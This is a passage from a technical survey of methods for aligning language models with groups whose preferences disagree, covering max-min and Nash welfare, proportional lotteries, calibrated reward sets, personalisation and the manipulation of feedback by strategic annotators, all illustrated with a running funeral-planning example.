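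Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the max-min idea directly to DPO, without separate reward models. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, which is also the name of an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm.) Each group has a weight, and the algorithm draws one comparison at a time. It calculates the DPO loss, which is high when the policy predicts the person's choice badly, and updates the weight of that person's group:

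new weight ∝ old weight · exp(η · (N/N_g) · loss).

Here η is a step size, N is the total number of comparisons, and N_g is the number from group g. The factor N/N_g compensates for the algorithm drawing small groups less often. The algorithm then rescales the weights to add up to one and adjusts the policy, taking larger steps for groups with more weight.

Cai and colleagues classify this as a non-game method, but Ramesh and colleagues describe it as a zero-sum game between the policy and an opponent who chooses the group weights. In a simplified setting where developers train only the model's last layer, they prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium. After T steps, the worst group's loss under the averaged parameters is within a constant times 1/√T of its lowest possible value.

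That guarantee concerns how well the policy predicts a group's choices, not how well it serves the group. A group that splits 60 to 40 on every question has a loss of at least 0.67 under any policy, while one that splits 90 to 10 can reach 0.33. The method may therefore keep adding weight to a group because its members disagree, even when no policy could serve the group as a whole better.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm based on IPO, using Gemma-2B and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It gave more weight to the two countries that started out behind. Over five runs, it improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. In simulations, the algorithm also did better than giving small groups more weight in proportion to how little data they had, because some groups' preferences are harder to learn for reasons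 other than size. The researchers say it offers no significant advantage when groups are balanced and their preferences are about equally hard to learn.

The survey experiment involves less compromise than it seems to. The prompt names the country the model is answering for, so one model can give Egypt and Japan different answers. Within each country, the training data uses the most popular option as the preferred answer and a random other option as the rejected one, so it leaves out the preferences of people who disagreed with the most popular view.

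### Allowing for uncertainty about the groups

Cai and colleagues call the method of Zhong and colleagues Pessimistic Nash Bargaining. The method estimates each group's reward from a fixed set of comparisons, then works out a range of rewards that would also fit those comparisons reasonably well. It is pessimistic because it scores each policy by the lowest Nash product that any rewards in this range would give it. A policy that looks good only because the data contain little information about its answers therefore gets a low score. The method picks the policy with the highest score.

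With high probability, the Nash product of the chosen policy falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant times

C · √[(r² + d r² log(d)/M + log(M/δ))/n].

Here n is the number of comparisons per group, M is the number of groups, d is the number of features and r is the number of shared traits. C is large if the data rarely cover the kinds of answers the best policy would give, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per group halves the bound.

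Zhong and colleagues prove bounds of the same form for the average and max-min welfare functions, so a shortage of data is no reason to prefer one over the other. They also show that the chosen policy is nearly Pareto efficient, meaning no other policy would help one group much without hurting another.

These guarantees cover only policies that always give the same answer to the same prompt. Under that restriction, the choice of welfare function may make no difference. For the funeral prompt alone, all three rules give d in table A and a secular plan in table B. The differences between 64%, 90% and 100% arise only if the policy can randomize its answers.

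In a simulation with 24 groups and nine possible answers, the method came closer to the best Nash product than a single pooled reward did at every sample size. More data did not fix the pooled reward's shortfall. Giving every group equal weight in the pool did not fix it either, so the shortfall came more from discarding who held which preference than from some groups supplying more comparisons. The simulation followed the theory's assumptions, so it checks the method but isn't evidence about people.

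### Where the groups come from

Zhong and colleagues assume that the developer knows which group each comparison comes from and how much each group should count. Comparisons often have no group labels. Demographic data can supply some, but the studies of annotators found much disagreement within age groups and political camps.

Expectation-maximisation doesn't require group labels, but it does require a record of which comparisons came from the same person. In the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, it assigned every user to the right group after four rounds. This was close to the easiest possible case, because each user was following one of two opposite instructions. Suppose two groups have known, opposite tastes, and each person's choices match their group's taste nine times out of ten. Three comparisons are then enough to place a person correctly 97% of the time. If the choices match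 only six times out of ten, about 85 comparisons are needed. The procedure can also produce a poor division if the initial reward models are badly chosen, so developers usually run it from several starting points.

Chakraborty and colleagues set the number of groups to two in advance, which was the true number in their simulation. With too few groups, a minority can again be outvoted, this time within its own group. Suppose the religious 40% consist of 30% who want a Christian service and 10% who want a Hindu one. An algorithm that looks for two groups may put them together, and the reward it fits to that group will favour the Christian service. Max-min would then protect religious people as a whole, but not the Hindu users among them.

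Splitting a group can change the result just as much if every group has equal weight, as in the work of Zhong and colleagues, even though nobody's preferences change. With one secular and one religious group, the equally weighted average in table A always gives d. If the algorithm instead finds the three secular types, there are four groups, and the average never gives d. The Nash product gives d 100% of the time with two groups and 56% with four. Weighting groups by their share of the population avoids this problem, and max-min gives d 64% of the time with either grouping.

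Max-min has a different problem when there are many groups, because each group has less data and so a less reliable reward. The group with the lowest estimate is then often one whose utility the developer has underestimated. If 20 groups are equally well off and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the lowest estimate will be about 0.19 too low on average. A few careless raters can also end up in a group of their own, and training may then mostly fit the policy to their mistakes.

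Zhong and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Lee and colleagues that models preferences as varying with each user's context instead of using a fixed list of groups. This approach handles differences within groups better, but max-min over individuals would be even more sensitive to error, and a developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each person.

Developers can choose the number of groups by checking how well each way of dividing people predicts choices left out of the training data. This favours large groups. If giving 2% of people their own reward model raises the accuracy of predictions about them from 50% to 90%, overall accuracy rises by only 0.8 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

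## Can a model give each view its share of the answers?

Random dictatorship picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite answer. It needs neither utilities nor a list of groups. Each answer's probability equals its share of first choices, so in the funeral example each secular plan gets 20% and the religious ceremony d gets 40%.

The rule ignores how much people care. In table A, the religious minority has more at stake, but the majority's milder preference still prevails 60% of the time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes the more general criticism that random dictatorship can satisfy a majority's weak preferences even when this harms a minority much more than it helps the majority. In table B, the majority has more at stake but still gets d 40% of the time.

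### The same votes can hide different favourites

Random dictatorship requires knowing people's first choices, which pairwise votes don't reveal. The five equally large types below produce the same vote shares as the original funeral example.

| Share | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 20% | a, d, b, c |
| 20% | b, d, c, a |
| 20% | c, d, a, b |
| 20% | a, b, c, d |
| 20% | c, b, a, d |

Again a beats b, b beats c, c beats a, and each of them beats d, always by 60 to 40. But nobody in this population ranks d first, so random dictatorship would never give d, whereas it would give d 40% of the time in the original population. A method that uses only the votes can't distinguish the two populations. Kim and colleagues prove the same point with a smaller example with three answers.

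Their own method therefore settles for an upper limit. Everyone who ranks an answer first votes for it in every comparison, so the share of such people can't exceed the answer's worst result:

u(y) = the smallest value of P(y over y′) among all other answers y′.

The policy then divides these limits by their sum:

π(y) = u(y) / (sum of all the limits).

In the funeral example, every answer's worst result is 40%. These four limits add up to 1.6, so each answer gets 0.4/1.6, or 25%. The true share for d is 40%, so it gets 0.625 of its share. No rule based on these votes could guarantee a better ratio, because some answer must get 25% or less, and for each of the four answers there is a population with these votes in which 40% rank it first.

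A model choosing among the four answers at random would also produce this result. In the example with the short prayer, the votes are more informative. At worst, the secular plan gets 60%, the plan with the prayer gets 40%, and the full religious service gets 0%, because everyone prefers the plan with the prayer. The policy gives the first two answers 60% and 40% of the time and never gives the third, which matches people's first choices exactly.

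Kim and colleagues call their requirement population-proportional alignment. A rule meets it if every answer gets at least some positive fraction α of its share of first choices, where α may depend on the population. For their rule, α is at least one divided by the sum of the limits, which a developer can calculate from the votes. Their rule is also monotonic, unlike a maximal lottery. When plan a's lead over plan b grew from 60–40 to 70–30 in the earlier example, the maximal lottery chose plan a less often, but their rule raises plan a's probability from 25% to 26.7%.

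The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. Suppose every vote among M answers is tied. Any policy gives some answer a probability of at most 1/M, and half the population might rank that answer first while the other half ranks it last. The ratio of the answer's probability to the share of people who rank it first would then be at most 2/M, which is 0.5 with four answers and 0.002 with a thousand.

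Reworded copies cause a related problem. If the chatbot can phrase each secular plan in ten equally good ways, there are 31 answers, each with a worst result of 40%, and d's probability drops from 25% to about 3%. A developer therefore has to group texts that give the same answer before applying Kim and colleagues' rule to a language model.

### Proportional shares against majority rule

Majority rule and proportionality are incompatible even with two answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer y to y′ and the other 40% prefer y′. A Condorcet-consistent rule must always give y, because y is the Condorcet winner. So y′ has probability zero, but proportionality requires it to have a positive probability because 40% of people rank it first.

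Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a point between the two with a parameter, here written κ:

π(y) is proportional to u(y) · exp(κ · u(y)).

(The paper's symbol for κ is β, but it is not the KL weight.) With κ = 0, this is the proportional rule. As κ grows, the policy concentrates on the answer that does best in its worst comparison. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in every comparison, and any other answer gets less than half in at least one, so the winner's probability approaches 1. For a 60–40 split between two answers, κ = 10 gives the majority's answer 92% of the time. For a 51–49 split, it gives the more popular answer only 56% of the time, so a tiny shift in opinion doesn't reverse the outcome. In the funeral example, κ has no effect because the four limits are equal.

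The researchers tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, sampling 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. They measured how often people preferred a policy's recommendation to a film drawn at random. They also divided each film's probability under the policy by the share of people who ranked it first, and reported the lowest ratio.

| Method | Win rate against random choice | Lowest ratio |
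|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule, κ = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional rule, very large κ | 77.8% | 0 |
| Reward training | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |

Proportionality lowers the win rate by about 18 percentage points here. Some loss is unavoidable, because the win rate is based on votes and a policy loses votes whenever it recommends a minority's favourite.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, in two phases. The first trained a model to find the rival that does best against each answer, which gives the limits. The second trained the policy to match the resulting probabilities. One task was to name a favourite colour out of ten, with 1,000 simulated people. The others used 52,000 ordinary prompts and two simulated groups, making up 80% and 20% of the population, which differed over the expertise or the friendliness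 of an answer. Each table cell gives the win rate against the original model, then the lowest ratio.

| Task | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6%, 0.088 | 84.3%, 0.0003 | 85.7%, 0.0000 |
| Expertise | 76.1%, 0.143 | 76.4%, 0.127 | 77.0%, 0.132 |
| Friendliness | 84.0%, 0.501 | 85.3%, 0.364 | 84.8%, 0.379 |

The colour task shows the expected trade-off, but the worst-served colour still got less than a tenth of its share under the proportional rule. The results for the two groups are further from the theory, which predicts a ratio of exactly 1 when there are only two kinds of answer. If the smaller group was the worse served, as seems likely, its kind of answer made up about 3% of answers in the expertise task and 10% in the friendliness task, instead of 20%. DPO did almost as well on expertise. Kim and colleagues attribute the weak trade-off to noise, since GPT-4.1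 had to classify each answer as one group's or the other's, and they describe the experiments as initial evidence. The KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, may also have contributed.

### A set of reward functions

Another way to preserve disagreement is to train several reward functions, each with a consistent view. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call a weighted set of reward functions *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers y and y′, the total weight of the functions that prefer y to y′ equals the share of people who do. If 40% of people prefer d to a, functions with 40% of the total weight should score d higher. The developer trains one policy on each function. For each request, the system can draw a policy at random according to its weight, pick the one that suits the user,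 or show answers from all of them.

A small set of reward functions is enough for approximate calibration, much as a small opinion poll can be informative. If a developer knew the reward functions of k randomly chosen people, the average squared error in each vote share would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, the typical error is therefore 10 percentage points or less, regardless of the size of the population or the number of prompts. Perfect calibration is much harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single prompt with known vote shares, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) adds that a small set of rankings can't always reproduce the pairwise proportions of a population. A small set can do so when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the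 answers lie on a line, such as from secular to religious, and people like an answer less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the set by fitting the first reward function to the vote shares, training the next on the errors that remain, adjusting all the weights, and repeating. The method requires several judgments of each comparison but no record of who made them. On four datasets, sets of two to four functions predicted the vote shares better than any single function that assigns the whole vote to one answer, and the gains levelled off at about six functions. That baseline is weak for predicting votes, because assigning the whole vote to the majority answer gives a squared error of 0.16 on a 60–40 vote, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward can predict such a vote exactly. The baseline better describes trained policies,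 since a policy that optimises one reward with a small KL penalty nearly always gives the same answer.

Calibration doesn't guarantee that a minority's favourite ever appears. Five equally weighted reward functions, one for each ranking in the table above, match the funeral votes perfectly, but none of them puts d first. If the original population produced the votes, 40% of people would never get their favourite from a model that draws from this set. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't ensure the right share of first choices.

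A calibrated set might also contain an extreme reward function. The paper proves that a developer can discard outliers without losing much calibration, but the result is weak where people disagree. If outliers are to hold at most a tenth of the weight, a function counts as an outlier only when it contradicts people's judgments more than 11 times as often as the best single function does. In the four datasets, even the best function contradicts at least 16% of judgments, so no function could contradict 11 times as many. This test also measures how unusual a view is, which is different from how harmful it is.

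### Several answers to choose from

A chatbot can avoid some of these problems by showing more than one answer. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a model that draws k answers from one policy and lets the user take the best. They prove that a suitable policy exists for which, against any rival that gives one answer, people find something at least as good among the k answers with probability

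k/(k + 1).

The guaranteed rate is 67% for two answers, 80% for four and 90% for nine. No method can guarantee a higher rate in general, because if people's rankings of a very large number of answers are completely random, any answer outside a set of k answers has a 1/(k + 1) chance of being ranked above all k.

The proof uses a game with k + 1 players, each of whom submits one answer. A player wins if a random person strictly prefers that player's answer to all the others. When all players use the same policy, each wins with the same probability, at most 1/(k + 1). In equilibrium, no player can do better by switching policies, so an answer from any other policy beats k answers from the equilibrium policy with probability at most 1/(k + 1).

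Drawing extra answers from an ordinary Nash policy may achieve nothing. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the Nash policy gives that answer every time, so extra draws only repeat it. In the funeral example, extra draws give people a choice of secular plans but never include d, so a rival policy that always suggests d still wins 40% of the votes.

With k = 2, the guarantee limits any rival to at most a third of the votes, so a suitable policy must sometimes include d. If religious users break ties at random, one equilibrium of the three-player game draws d 26% of the time and each secular plan just under 25%. About 45% of the pairs then contain d, and no rival wins more than 22% of the votes. A model that chose both answers together could give religious users their favourite every time by always showing d beside a randomly drawn secular plan, which would limit any rival to at most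 20%. Cai and Zheng prefer independent draws because a policy over pairs or larger sets is harder to train and doesn't fit standard methods.

The paper is purely theoretical and has no general proof that self-play reaches the equilibrium when the model gives more than one answer. A policy that mixes all the versions from training is guaranteed to reach it, but the developer has to store those versions. With two answers, a group of 30% may still never see its favourite. Lowering the threshold for being represented to 10% would take nine answers, and few users would read nine funeral plans.

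*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) examines a similar problem, choosing k models to represent a population. Its method ensures that any like-minded group larger than roughly 1/k of the population has some representation. A stricter standard would give larger groups proportionally more of the k places, but even complete data on people's choices among k models at a time isn't enough to determine whether a set of k models meets that standard.

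### A different answer for each user

If the chatbot has information about what each user wants, no compromise is needed. Suppose it gives religious users d and secular users one of the three secular plans at random. Average utility is then 0.94 in both utility tables, up from 0.70 and 0.86 with the best single answer.

In their later survey, Halpern and colleagues describe how developers can adapt a model to each user without training a separate one for everyone. The methods treat each person's reward as a mixture of a few shared components and estimate the weight of each component from a handful of that person's choices. A small add-on then adapts the shared model to the user. Telling a model to adopt a religious or secular perspective is easier, but the 2025 paper on calibrated rewards cites evidence that such instructions often produce inconsistent or stereotyped answers.

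Wrong guesses can cancel the benefit. If the chatbot identifies each user correctly 80% of the time, average utility is 0.81 in table A and 0.82 in table B. Table B's figure is lower than the 0.86 from giving everyone secular plans, because a secular user who gets d by mistake loses far more than a religious user gains from a correct guess. The chatbot would need to be right more than 87% of the time to exceed 0.86. Demographics predict individual preferences poorly, so the chatbot would often do better to ask the user.

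Personalisation removes the conflict only if the answer affects nobody but the user. If a user asks for help planning a funeral, their brothers and sisters may want a different ceremony. An accurate answer about how to get around a fishing limit may please the user but harm everyone else who fishes there. Tailoring the answer to the user leaves these conflicts in place and gives all the weight to the user's interests.

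Personalised answers may also have drawbacks for the user. The survey warns that they can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, and it mentions calls to limit personalisation. This is one reason Halpern and colleagues favour a small set of reward functions over a separate one for each person.

### Facts, safety and the single draw

Sampling answers by popularity makes no sense for a factual question. If 20% of people believe a false answer, a proportional policy gives it to one user in five. The policy also reproduces voting mistakes. If everyone prefers the same answer but 11% of the votes go to the other one by mistake, the policy gives the worse answer 11% of the time.

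The problem gets worse as the number of poor answers grows. If one good answer gets 89% of the votes against each of 99 poor answers, and the poor answers tie with one another, each poor answer has a limit of 0.11. Kim and colleagues' rule then gives the good answer less than 8% of the time. Setting κ = 10 raises this to 99.5%, but when there are two answers, it also cuts the share of an answer that a real 40% minority prefers to 8%. A developer can't tell from vote shares alone which answers are mistakes, so they have to remove poor answers beforehand or find out which disagreements are real, for example by asking the same people twice.

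Even a small chance of giving harmful instructions is too high, because a user can ask again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is 88%. Halpern and colleagues accept that proportional representation is the wrong aim for some sensitive or highly contested questions, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They add that frequent refusals make a model less useful and that an apparently neutral answer can still be framed in a biased way. A developer could first exclude false and dangerous answers, then sample only from the rest. The funeral plans would all pass this filter, but people also disagree about what is unsafe, so the filter also needs a rule for handling disagreement.

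The other objection is that a user sees only one draw. A religious user whose chatbot suggests a secular funeral gains nothing from other users being offered d. One reply is that people ask many questions. If a model has an independent 40% chance of siding with a 40% minority on each of ten questions, a member of that minority has only a 0.6% chance of never getting her preferred answer. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) studies proportionality over a sequence of decisions. It finds that when a majority and a minority have nearly opposite priorities, averaging the priorities or using Borda's rule leaves the minority with almost none of its share, however long the sequence. Repeated draws would avoid this outcome.

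This reply works for recipes or bedtime stories, where one disappointing answer matters little. It is much less convincing for a parent's funeral, because people plan too few of them for the draws to even out. In that case, the chatbot could show a secular and a religious plan side by side, or ask which kind the family wants.

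## What happens when groups or developers act strategically?

The methods so far assume that people report what they really want. But someone who knows how the developer will combine the reports may get an outcome they like more by misreporting their preferences.

Suppose the developer of the funeral chatbot uses max-min, which serves the worst-off group, and asks each group for its utilities. In table A, if both groups report honestly, the chatbot gives the religious ceremony d 64% of the time and both groups get a utility of 0.64. Suppose the secular majority instead claims that d is worth 0 to it, when it is really worth 0.5. If d has probability p, the majority's utility then appears to be 0.9(1 − p). The developer sets this equal to the minority's utility, p, so the chatbot gives d 47% of the time. The majority's true utility rises to 0.71, and the minority's falls to 0.47. The same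 lie has a larger effect under the other two welfare functions.

| Welfare function | Chance of d | Majority's true utility | Minority's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | from 100% to 0% | from 0.50 to 0.90 | from 1.00 to 0 |
| Nash product | from 90% to 40% | from 0.54 to 0.74 | from 0.90 to 0.40 |
| Max-min | from 64% to 47% | from 0.64 to 0.71 | from 0.64 to 0.47 |

Minorities can lie too. Under max-min, a group can gain by appearing badly off, so the religious group in table A could claim that even d is worth only 0.5 to it. If the majority is honest, the developer then gives d every time. In table B, religious people value a secular plan at 0.8 but could claim that it is worth nothing. The developer would then give d 47% of the time instead of 9%. Each religious person would gain 0.08, and each secular person would lose 0.34.

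This lie produces the same reports as the majority's lie in table A, so a developer who sees only the reports can't tell which group lied, or whether either did.

### What voting rules can't achieve

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that almost every voting rule sometimes lets people gain by misreporting their preferences. Their theorem concerns rules that take everyone's ranking and pick one answer. If at least three answers can win and nobody can ever gain by misreporting, the rule is a dictatorship that always picks the same person's favourite. With only two answers, majority voting is strategyproof.

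Borda's rule, which reward training follows in the idealised case, is therefore open to manipulation. In the earlier example with a short prayer, the compromise plan had a Borda score of 0.7 and the secular plan 0.6. If slightly more than a third of the secular majority falsely ranks the compromise below the full religious service, the compromise's score drops below 0.6 and the secular plan wins.

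Gibbard also proved a version for rules that choose by lottery. As Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) state it in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a strategyproof lottery must be a random mixture of dictatorships and "duples", which are rules that only ever choose between two fixed answers. (Gibbard's own version is slightly wider. In place of dictatorships, it allows rules that depend on one person's report without always giving that person's favourite.)

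This rules out maximal lotteries, and therefore Nash learning. Suppose the people who rank the funeral plans a, b, c value b at 0.95 instead of 0.9. If everyone votes honestly, the Nash policy gives each secular plan a third of the time, which is worth 0.92 to them. If they all claim to prefer b to a, b becomes the Condorcet winner, so the policy always gives b and they get 0.95.

Several quite different lotteries remain possible. The developer could apply any of the three below to the funeral example, and nobody could gain by lying.

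| Lottery | a, b and c, each | d |
|---|---|---|
| A random person's favourite | 20% | 40% |
| A random person's choice from a random pair | 27% | 20% |
| The majority's choice from a random pair | 33% | 0% |

So a strategyproof rule can give a minority its full share or nothing. The second lottery needs only ordinary pairwise votes and gives each answer a probability proportional to its Borda score.

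Both theorems assume that people may have any preferences and that the rule depends only on their reports. Researchers have tried to get around the theorems by adding payments, checking reports against later events, restricting the possible preferences, or accepting some manipulation and limiting its effect.

### Charging groups for their influence

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the "RLHF Game", in which a company trains one model for several paying groups, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialisations. Each group reports its size and a reward model. Scores can't be negative, and all groups must scale them in the same way. The company then maximises the sum of the groups' rewards, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

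Without payments, a group can usually gain by lying. Sun and colleagues prove that a group can gain by understating the reward of its least favourite answer, whatever the others report. The result requires that the group isn't indifferent between all the answers, that it gives each a positive reward, and that the trained model gives every answer some probability. They also show that groups that value some answer at zero are very likely to gain by lying.

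Their remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme from auction theory. Each group pays for what its presence costs everyone else:

payment = best total for the others without the group − total for the others with the group,

where both totals include the penalty. Take 100 people with the utilities in table A and leave out the penalty. Honest reports lead to d every time, because d is worth 70 points in total and a secular plan only 54. Without the religious group, the secular majority would get a plan worth 54 points to it, but with the group it gets d, worth 30. The religious group therefore pays 24. The majority doesn't change the outcome and pays nothing. If it lied about d, it would gain 24 points from getting a secular plan, but it would have to pay the 40 points that the religious group loses.

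Under this scheme, honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it. But the religious group has to pay 0.6 points per person to get d. The calculation also treats utility and money as interchangeable, so a poor group's preferences may appear weaker than they are.

The scheme requires the objective to be a sum, so that the company can subtract one group's part. Sun and colleagues note that the scheme doesn't work for the Nash product or max-min. With n groups, the company also needs n extra training runs, each leaving out one group. It could save computation by comparing checkpoints from the main run instead, but this weakens the guarantee of honesty. Stopping the extra runs early also saves computation and preserves the guarantee, but can make some payments negative.

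The experiments used Llama 2 7B and two pairs of simulated groups. In the first pair, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. In the second, one wanted good summaries and the other wanted faithful ones. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its difference from the other group. With the payments, honesty gave the best result in every reported case. The setting resembles a shared business service more than ordinary RLHF, where the developer pays the annotators.

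### Rewarding accurate annotators

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence instead of money as the incentive. In each round, which might last a week, annotators report how likely one answer is to be better than another. The system takes a weighted average of their reports, trains the model with DPO, and observes which answers customers actually prefer. It then updates each annotator's weight:

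new weight = old weight × (1 − α · average squared error).

Here α is a step size, and the error is the difference between the annotator's report and the customers' choice, which is recorded as 1 or 0. An annotator who thinks an answer has a 70% chance of winning expects a squared error of 0.21 if she reports 70%, but 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%. An annotator who wants as much weight as possible should therefore report honestly.

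Hao and Duan compare the system's error with that of the best single annotator. Over T rounds, the total excess error grows in proportion to √T, so the average excess per round approaches zero. This average does not approach zero if all annotators always have equal weight. In simulations with randomly generated preferences, the weights came to reflect the annotators' accuracy. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies a similar game in which the platform asks only one worker in each round.

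This method assumes that the customers' choice is the right answer, which is a serious problem for minorities. Suppose customers prefer a secular plan to d by 60 to 40, and annotators report their own preferences with certainty. A secular annotator then has an average squared error of 0.4, and a religious one has 0.6. With 100 annotators and 100 rounds, the step size that Hao and Duan recommend is about 0.2. By the end, the religious annotator has about 1% of a secular annotator's weight. She could keep her weight by predicting what customers will choose, but then the system would never learn what she wants.

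Kleine Buening and colleagues question the motive that Hao and Duan assume. They think strategic annotators are more likely to care about what the final model does.

### The price of strategyproof training

Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a strategyproof training method that needs no payments. They assume each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features and aim for the highest average reward. They first show that annotators can manipulate both MaxMin-RLHF and a method by Zhong and colleagues that maximises average welfare.

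In the worst case, a single annotator can make the second method's policy almost worthless. In the example that shows this, she slightly prefers an answer that nobody else wants. The answer is rich in a feature that nobody cares about, so she claims to care about it intensely. The example relies on the honest annotators having very mild preferences, so that all of them together only just balance one person who claims the maximum. If the developer scaled everyone's weights to the same total, this particular attack would fail with three or more annotators.

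Preventing manipulation can also lower average utility. With k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average in the worst case. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them, but share a second choice worth almost as much. All other answers are worth almost nothing. A policy that always gives the shared second choice has an average utility close to 1. Random dictatorship gives each person their favourite only a tenth of the time, for an average of about 0.1. Duples don't help, because with many possible answers a fixed pair is unlikely to include the shared second choice.

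The usual loss may be much smaller. In the funeral example, random dictatorship achieves 86% of the best average in table A and 79% in table B.

Kleine Buening and colleagues do better by restricting the problem to cases where the developer can adjust each feature of the answers independently. Their method estimates every annotator's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. If the estimates are exact, only the sign of each median matters, so nobody can gain by exaggerating.

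In the earlier population, the secular 60% subtract one point for each step of religiosity and the religious 40% add two, so the average weight is 0.2, which favours religious answers. If secular people claimed to subtract two points, the average would drop to −0.4 and the policy would switch to favouring secular answers. The median is negative in both cases, and it stays negative if the religious group exaggerates. But using the median amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so it protects the religious group from secular exaggeration by removing the advantage that its stronger preference gave it.

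When the weights are estimated, an annotator can still gain a little, but the limit on that gain shrinks as each annotator labels more comparisons, provided the comparisons cover all kinds of answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the policy approaches the best average as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. Their proof relies on a lemma that the median of people's weights approaches the average as more people take part, which is true for symmetrical populations but not for lopsided ones. In the funeral population, the median stays near −1 and the average near 0.2 however many people take part.

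### Limiting what a group can gain

The proportional rule of Kim and colleagues doesn't stop individuals from gaining by lying, but it limits how over-represented a group can become. The group consists of everyone who ranks a given answer first. If it has a population share of w, and u is the answer's vote share in its worst comparison, then no coordinated misreporting can raise the answer's probability above

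u/(u + 1 − w), which is at most (1 + w)/2.

For d, both u and w are 0.4, so the religious group can't push d above 40%. Honest votes give d 25%. The group's best strategy is for all its members to vote as if they ranked the secular plans a, b, c. The worst vote shares of b and c then fall to 20% and that of a rises to 60%, so the probability of d becomes 0.4/1.4, or 29%. This hardly counts as lying, since the members don't care which secular plan wins.

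The simpler bound, (1 + w)/2, is weak for small groups because it allows a group of 10% to reach 55%. Reward training and Nash learning have no bound of this kind without a KL penalty. In the test with 20 films, one group's manipulation raised the probability of its favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under reward training, 1.2 points under Nash learning, and 0.09 points under Kim and colleagues' rule with κ = 1.

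### When everyone exaggerates

Several groups may manipulate the same model at once. In *The Battling Influencers Game* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), each data provider has a target position for the trained model. Each provider submits data representing a position within a limited range, and the model's final position is a weighted average of the submitted positions.

The researchers prove that if all the targets differ, then in any equilibrium where providers don't randomise, every provider except at most one exaggerates to the limit. A provider that still has room to move will move unless the model is already on its target, and the model can't be on two different targets at once.

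Suppose two equally influential providers can choose positions from 0 to 6, and their targets are 1 and 2. Honest data would put the model at 1.5. In equilibrium, the first provider submits 0 and the second submits 4, so the model ends up at 2. The second provider reaches its target by pretending to be on the opposite side of the centre.

Wu and colleagues also simulated this with preference labels. Two players with targets of −0.1 and 0.3 each labelled 10,000 pairs of answers, and could pretend to have any target from −1 to 1. With honest labels, the trained model ended up at 0.103. The players then took turns choosing the false target that helped them most, until one pretended to want −1 and the other 1. The model then ended up at 0.024, closer to 0, the middle of the permitted range, than to 0.1, the midpoint of the players' real targets. This helped the player whose target was nearer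 0 and hurt the other.

Groups of different sizes have different amounts of influence. Suppose funeral advice can range from 0 (entirely secular) to 10 (entirely religious). The secular majority supplies 60% of the data and wants 3, while the religious minority supplies 40% and wants 8.

| Who exaggerates | Where the model ends up |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.0 |
| Only the majority | 3.2 |
| Only the minority | 5.8 |
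| Both | 4.0 |

The minority is better off exaggerating whatever the majority does. But if both groups exaggerate, the minority does worse than if both were honest.

### Who can afford to organise?

Whether manipulation helps a minority depends partly on which groups coordinate. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups often organise more easily than large ones, because each member receives a larger share of the benefit. A close-knit religious community might coordinate its feedback while millions of mildly secular users do not.

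But a poor or scattered minority may lack the money to organise, and may have no one who understands how the developer trains the model. In Wu and colleagues' game, a provider's weight can represent its budget. A company or political campaign that pays for thousands of labels could outweigh both groups of ordinary users.

A single annotator usually has little reason to lie, since one label among thousands barely changes the model. But a few annotators acting together could have a noticeable effect when the workforce is small, as with InstructGPT, where only 40 contractors provided the rankings.

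Filters meant to catch manipulation can also remove honest dissenters.

These papers' evidence for strategic annotation is theoretical or simulated. Sun and colleagues designed the false reports themselves, Hao and Duan generated their annotators' preferences at random, and Wu and colleagues simulated their players. Hao and Duan take their examples of real behaviour from other fields, such as users who give extreme ratings to shift an average and weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain. These analogies make strategic annotation plausible, but they don't show how common it is or whether it has noticeably changed any deployed model.

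### Models that choose whom to serve

Developers can also act strategically when they choose which users to please. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, study a related situation in which language models run social media accounts and compete for attention. Each model decides how much weight to give to each of several groups, and then answers like a mixture of models trained on those groups' data. Three incentives affect this choice:

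- Attention rewards a model for giving weight to large groups.
- Consistency penalises it for combining groups that contradict each other.
- Diversity penalises it for resembling its competitors.

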